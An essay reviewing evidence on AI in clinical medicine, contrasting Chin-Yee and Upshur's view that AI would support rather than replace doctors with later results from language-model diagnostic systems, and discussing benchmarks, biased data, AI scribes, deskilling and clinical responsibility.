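Algorithms can change what doctors do if the hospital pairs their predictions with prompts. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients, in which oncologists received mortality predictions and nudges to talk to patients about their illness and priorities. The share of encounters with high-risk patients that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Use of cancer drugs such as chemotherapy near the end of life fell from 10.4%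 to 7.5%.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the nudges, and most high-risk encounters still included no conversation. But the trial does count against part of the briefing's argument. When to discuss prognosis is one of the questions Chin-Yee and Upshur reserve for practical wisdom, and many oncologists left to their own judgement were not raising it at all. An algorithm helped with the timing, though the oncologist still had to work out what to say.

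According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, predicting survival and other end-of-life outcomes is still the most studied use of machine learning in the field.

### Why they expected support rather than replacement

Chin-Yee and Upshur predicted, partly on technical grounds, that AI would support doctors and was unlikely to replace them. Existing tools did narrow tasks, and someone had to interpret the output before it could affect a patient's care. Few tools had undergone prospective validation, meaning a test on new patients as they arrive. Some needed so much local data and equipment that they would be hard to move to another hospital. Babylon Health was developing an app to triage and diagnose patients, but the app's safety and effectiveness were still uncertain.

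These reasons for caution were sensible in 2020, but they were bound to weaken as developers built broader tools and tested them properly. For instance, the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested at four health systems has since had the kind of validation Chin-Yee and Upshur found lacking.

They also argue that many clinical tasks are by nature hard to encode as an algorithm. Even when software makes the right diagnosis, someone has to explain it to the patient and carry out a plan, often when the patient has several illnesses and little help at home.

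Machine learning weakens the point about encoding, because nobody has to write the rule down. A doctor's inability to say how she does something is therefore poor evidence that a computer cannot do it. Avati and colleagues thought it might be impossible to state the criteria for palliative care explicitly, yet the palliative team agreed with their model's selection in all 50 charts. The point about explaining and carrying out a plan depends, like the duty to advise, on whether patients need a responsible person or only skilful help, which better technology might supply.

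Chin-Yee and Upshur also considered the hope that AI would take over routine work and give doctors more time with patients. They thought this was possible but far from automatic. Electronic records had made data easier to collect but had also contributed to burnout and harmed relationships with patients.

### Training doctors

Chin-Yee and Upshur think medical students should learn about AI alongside other statistical methods, so that they can judge whether a tool is valid and whether it suits their patients. Students should also study AI's social and ethical effects. Chin-Yee and Upshur want the humanities and social sciences in the core curriculum, and they want teachers to use difficult moments on the wards to get students to reflect and practise empathy. They worry that students who rely on AI uncritically will get less of the experience that develops practical wisdom.

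A hospital pilot gives some support to the emphasis on communication. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (2023), doctors received alerts from a mortality model but no training in discussing serious illness or the goals of care. The researchers thought the alerts might have had a greater effect if the doctors had been trained first.

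## 2021 to 2026: the view against newer medical AI

In 2020, Chin-Yee and Upshur expected AI to support doctors rather than replace them, partly because each tool did one narrow job. Large language models have weakened that reason. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. One model can then read a referral letter, ask a patient what is wrong and adapt its next question to the reply, without anyone first turning the patient's words into diagnosis codes.

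Earlier models mostly lacked the patient's story. A language model can find in a doctor's note that the man with high blood pressure lost his job and stopped taking his tablets, or he can answer its question about whether he still takes them. The violinist can type in how numb fingers would affect her career. Chin-Yee and Upshur's claim that values and goals are hard to enter into a model is therefore much weaker now.

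It is unclear whether people will tell software such things. The man might hide his money troubles from a machine, or find them easier to admit to a machine than to his doctor. The claim that someone must judge whether a tool applies is also weaker, because a system that picks its own tests and revises its own diagnosis does part of that work itself. The duty to advise is unchanged, because reading free text does not make software answerable for a decision.

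### Diagnosis one step at a time

Reuters reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, works in steps. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, and updates its working diagnosis as the answers come in. Antipov explains in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) that the system has a language model play several doctors. Some suggest diagnoses, while others look for weak points in them or choose the next question. In the main tests the model was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

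The researchers also built the test, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. A doctor or an AI system receives a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper has the full case and uses it to answer questions. If the doctor or system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. Another program then compares the final diagnosis with the true one and rates it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

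MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 36.1% when they could use reference works and the internet, and in 22.3% when they could not. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8% on 325 cases from emergency departments, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes as more typical. MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors contributed fairly little, since GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the difficult cases without it.

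These gaps are large, but the doctors were working in unusual conditions. They were general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency doctors, each working alone, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for a difficult case. Every patient in the difficult set had a disease to find, so the result is weak evidence about performance in a clinic where most headaches are harmless.

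The test also left out much of what Montgomery would call interpretation. Somebody had already examined each patient, worked out which details mattered and written them down, and the gatekeeper answered from that text. MAI-DxO chose questions and reasoned from the answers far better than the doctors did, but it did not have to get true answers from patients who were flustered, reluctant or likely to understate how much they drank.

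MAI-DxO's budget raises a question of values. With no limit on spending, it ordered tests with an estimated cost of $5,431 per case, compared with $4,725 for the doctors. A stricter setting lowered the cost to $2,241 with 80.9% accuracy, and the strictest to $1,303 with 79.6%. Compared with the strictest setting, having no limit costs about $4,100 more per case and solves 3.6 more cases in every hundred, which is roughly $115,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Someone has to decide whether that is worth paying, but a hospital could decide once for everybody, so the question doesn't necessarily call for practical wisdom at each bedside. The need for such wisdom is clearer when the extra tests would exhaust a frail patient who would rather go home.

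Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently. The results should show how much of the advantage remains when the history comes from a patient.

### Managing an illness over several visits

Google's AMIE, a conversational system that runs on the company's Gemini models, diagnoses patients, plans their treatment and follows how they respond from one visit to the next. It checks its plans against clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs. In June 2026 its developers published a study in *Nature* comparing it with 21 general practitioners. The study used simulated consultations for 100 cases in five specialties, with several visits per case. 冯 (2026) summarised it for a Chinese science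 newspaper in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*.

Overall, AMIE reasoned about management as well as the doctors. Its choices of treatments and tests were more precise, and its plans followed the guidelines more closely. It also did better than doctors on the harder questions in a new test of reasoning about medicines. Software now seems able to do some of the work that Chin-Yee and Upshur thought would remain after a correct diagnosis, namely devising and revising the plan. Arranging the care and helping the patient stick with it are further tasks.

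The scoring suited AMIE in one respect, because the researchers wrote the cases to reflect guidance from NICE and the *British Medical Journal*'s best-practice advice, and a plan that followed the guidance was usually a good one. A doctor who spares an 88-year-old woman a fifth daily tablet because she keeps falling might lose marks on such a test, although Sackett and colleagues defended this kind of expertise. The results that 冯 reports also concern the quality of the plans and include no ratings of empathy or of how well AMIE explained things to patients, so they don't show whether it can give the kind of advice that Chin-Yee and Upshur describe.

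A companion paper from Heidelberg University Hospital tested another system, MIRA, on more than 500 real emergency cases. MIRA can choose among more than 85,000 options for ordering tests, prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and admitting patients. Its diagnoses were correct in 87.8% of cases, against 78.1% for a panel of six doctors from different specialties. MIRA took each history by questioning a second AI agent that answered according to the patient's medical record, so here too a clinician had already drawn out the patient's story.

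### Patients from a Boston emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, came somewhat closer to ordinary practice. Their paper, published in *Science* in April 2026, used the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that works through a problem at length before answering. WRVO (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at several points between arrival and admission to hospital, and that it outperformed two experienced doctors overall. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That is a difference of about nine patients.

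The model did this with the charts as they stood, including the limited information available early in a visit. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers did not affect their care. The experiment cannot show whether a doctor would have accepted a correct suggestion or been misled by a wrong one. For this reason, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients.

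Other research from Harvard is less favourable to the models. Arya Rao and colleagues tested leading language models on successive stages of clinical reasoning, and HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises the results. The models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use that list to see what they still have to rule out. For a patient with chest pain, a model might correctly name a strained muscle as the cause but omit the torn artery that a doctor should rule out before sending him home. A score for the final answer alone, such as the one in Microsoft's test, would not reveal the omission.

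### People and facts missing from the data

Chin-Yee returned to the question of missing information in 2021, when he began a fellowship on compassion and AI. In an interview with Burza, in *Human versus machine*, he said that an algorithm used in clinical decisions considers only some variables, and that the omissions, such as ethnic background and socioeconomic status, can be considerable. He added that datasets often exclude whole groups of people. If genomic databases contain too few non-white patients, for example, doctors know less about what some of those patients' genetic variants mean for their prognosis.

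Language models help more with the first difficulty than with the second. A woman with leukaemia can tell the software where her family comes from and that she cannot afford to miss work. But if she carries a variant that geneticists have hardly studied in people of her ancestry, talking to the software will not supply the missing research. A haematologist lacks that research too. The danger with software is that it may give a confident prognosis anyway, and the haematologist may not know that the prognosis is based on little evidence.

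Better data could fix much of this, and Chin-Yee did not suggest otherwise. He planned to build prediction models for cancer patients in London, Ontario, and to compare how accurate they were using different data, including socioeconomic information. "We all want to have more accurate predictive tools," he told Burza. His remarks therefore support collecting better data as much as relying on a doctor's interpretation.

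### Who writes the note

In 2025 Chin-Yee and the philosopher Uwe Peters studied summaries in which language models overgeneralise research findings. In January 2026 Chin-Yee published the essay "The Death of the Consult Note" in *JAMA*. A consult note is a specialist's account of a patient for the doctor who asked for advice. Specialists dictated these notes for many years, but hospitals are now adopting AI scribes, programs that listen to the consultation and draft the note.

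The physician Craig Joseph summarises and answers the essay in *We let billing define the medical record*, on the website of Nordic, a health technology consultancy. He says Chin-Yee mourns the loss of narrative and the fading of clinical reasoning as a practised art. Joseph agrees that dictation had a real benefit, because a specialist who had to speak her conclusions aloud had to stop and commit to a view of what was wrong with the patient. This is a new form of the argument about narrative reasoning, in which telling the story is part of how the doctor works out what she thinks.

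But Joseph thinks the damage came much earlier. In 1968 the physician Larry Weed proposed organising records around a list of the patient's problems, so that other people could check the doctor's reasoning. Weed distrusted unaided judgement almost as much as Meehl did, and said in 2010 that he was "not interested in somebody's impression". Hospitals adopted his headings but, according to Joseph, used them to justify bills. The problem list came to include every diagnosis code ever attached to the patient. Doctors copied old examination findings into new notes and inserted stock phrases, which made the notes look thoughtful whether or not the doctor had considered the case carefully.

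If Joseph is right, AI scribes are taking over a kind of note that had already lost much of its value. He sees an opportunity, because a machine could write the billing record while the doctor writes a short account of her reasoning. He doubts that this will happen by default, since hospitals often judge scribes only by the time they save. He also admits that dictated notes were idiosyncratic and hard for others to use.

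Joseph's history helps correct nostalgia, but it doesn't refute the worry. A doctor who pastes in a stock examination may still write her own assessment at the end, and a scribe can now draft that too. Neither man's argument is complete without evidence that composing a note leads to better decisions, and Joseph offers none. The question also matters for software, because language models learn about patients largely from notes and would have less to work with if the notes became thinner. A scribe could also make notes richer by preserving something the patient said that a hurried doctor would have left out.

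### Learning to judge

The worry about the consult note is an instance of Chin-Yee and Upshur's broader worry about students who rely on AI. Alves and Alves (2025) develop this broader worry for nursing in *From data to meaning*. They fear that nurses will get used to consulting a device instead of exercising judgement, and that even very skilled nurses could decline by losing the chance to deliberate about particular patients, rather than by forgetting facts. They compare this to Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate.

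The argument is plausible, but Alves and Alves offer no measurements. A direct test would measure clinicians' performance without AI, then measure it again after they had used AI for several months and had it taken away. Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret. It would matter little if the tool were always available and better than the clinician had ever been, much as few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. But losing the ability to notice the tool's errors would be serious, because the case for keeping a doctor in charge depends on that ability.

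Practice also does not guarantee good judgement, as the skilled readers of case files in Meehl's book showed. Clinicians need to find out when they were wrong. A doctor in an emergency department may never hear what happened to the patients she sent home, and software could help by telling her.

Alves and Alves favour a principle called epistemic heed over rejecting AI. It means that nurses keep using their own judgement as far as possible while paying close attention to the software's output. In training, students would criticise the output, and teachers would mark them on their reasoning rather than on whether they agreed with the software. This seems sensible for students, but it is riskier for qualified staff, as the example of Melton's counsellors suggests.

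### Responsibility and design

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that responsibility should stay with clinicians. They start from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI already helps with diagnosis and with listing treatments, but they argue that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom and a moral agent who can answer for the choice. In their view, software is not such an agent because it has no consciousness and cannot respond to suffering as a call for help. They conclude that clinicians must keep the authority to overrule AI, and that hospitals must tell patients when they use it.

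They accept most of Meehl's ethical point. If evidence shows that a tool reduces errors in some task, a clinician who declines to use it without good reason fails in her professional duty. But they insist that an accurate forecast is not enough to determine the right decision, as the violinist's case also suggests.

They are less convincing when they say that larger datasets and better designs cannot make up for what AI lacks. Their reason is that clinical knowledge is more contextual than statistical, but language models handle a good deal of context. A better reason is that someone must be answerable, though this does not by itself show that the responsible person must also make the judgement in each case. A hospital's medical director can answer for an automated blood count without looking at each sample.

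Their own evidence shows how hard that supervision can be. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clinicians tend to accept an AI's agreement uncritically, and estimated that this leads to "false confirmation" in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Suppose a doctor and a tool each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on the wrong answer in 4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because the tool learned from doctors' records, the figure is 20%. The doctor's power to overrule the software doesn't help in these cases, because she already agrees with it. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

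One response is to build software that makes doctors think harder before they settle on an answer. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" gives the doctor a finished conclusion that competes with her own instead of helping her decide. They would prefer tools that counter common reasoning errors, such as anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and premature closure (ending the search too soon). Both errors appear to be more common among experts.

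Their main example is sepsis in children. Two children may have identical readings at noon, although one is getting worse and the other is nearly ready to go home. A model that uses only the noon readings gives both the same risk. Sokol and colleagues want tools that follow each child's course and help with decisions such as when to give antibiotics. They also note that the official definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which in practice means a doctor has ordered a test for one, so here too the records partly reflect doctors' suspicions.

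This proposal fits Chin-Yee and Upshur's pluralism, and MAI-DxO already does something like it by having simulated doctors criticise one another's diagnoses. A hospital could have them criticise the human doctor's diagnosis instead. But Sokol and colleagues wrote mainly about tools that predict a single outcome. When a system working alone solves more than twice as many hard cases as a doctor, leaving the diagnosis to the doctor could make patients worse off. Finding out would require a trial that compares the doctor, the software and the two together on the same patients.
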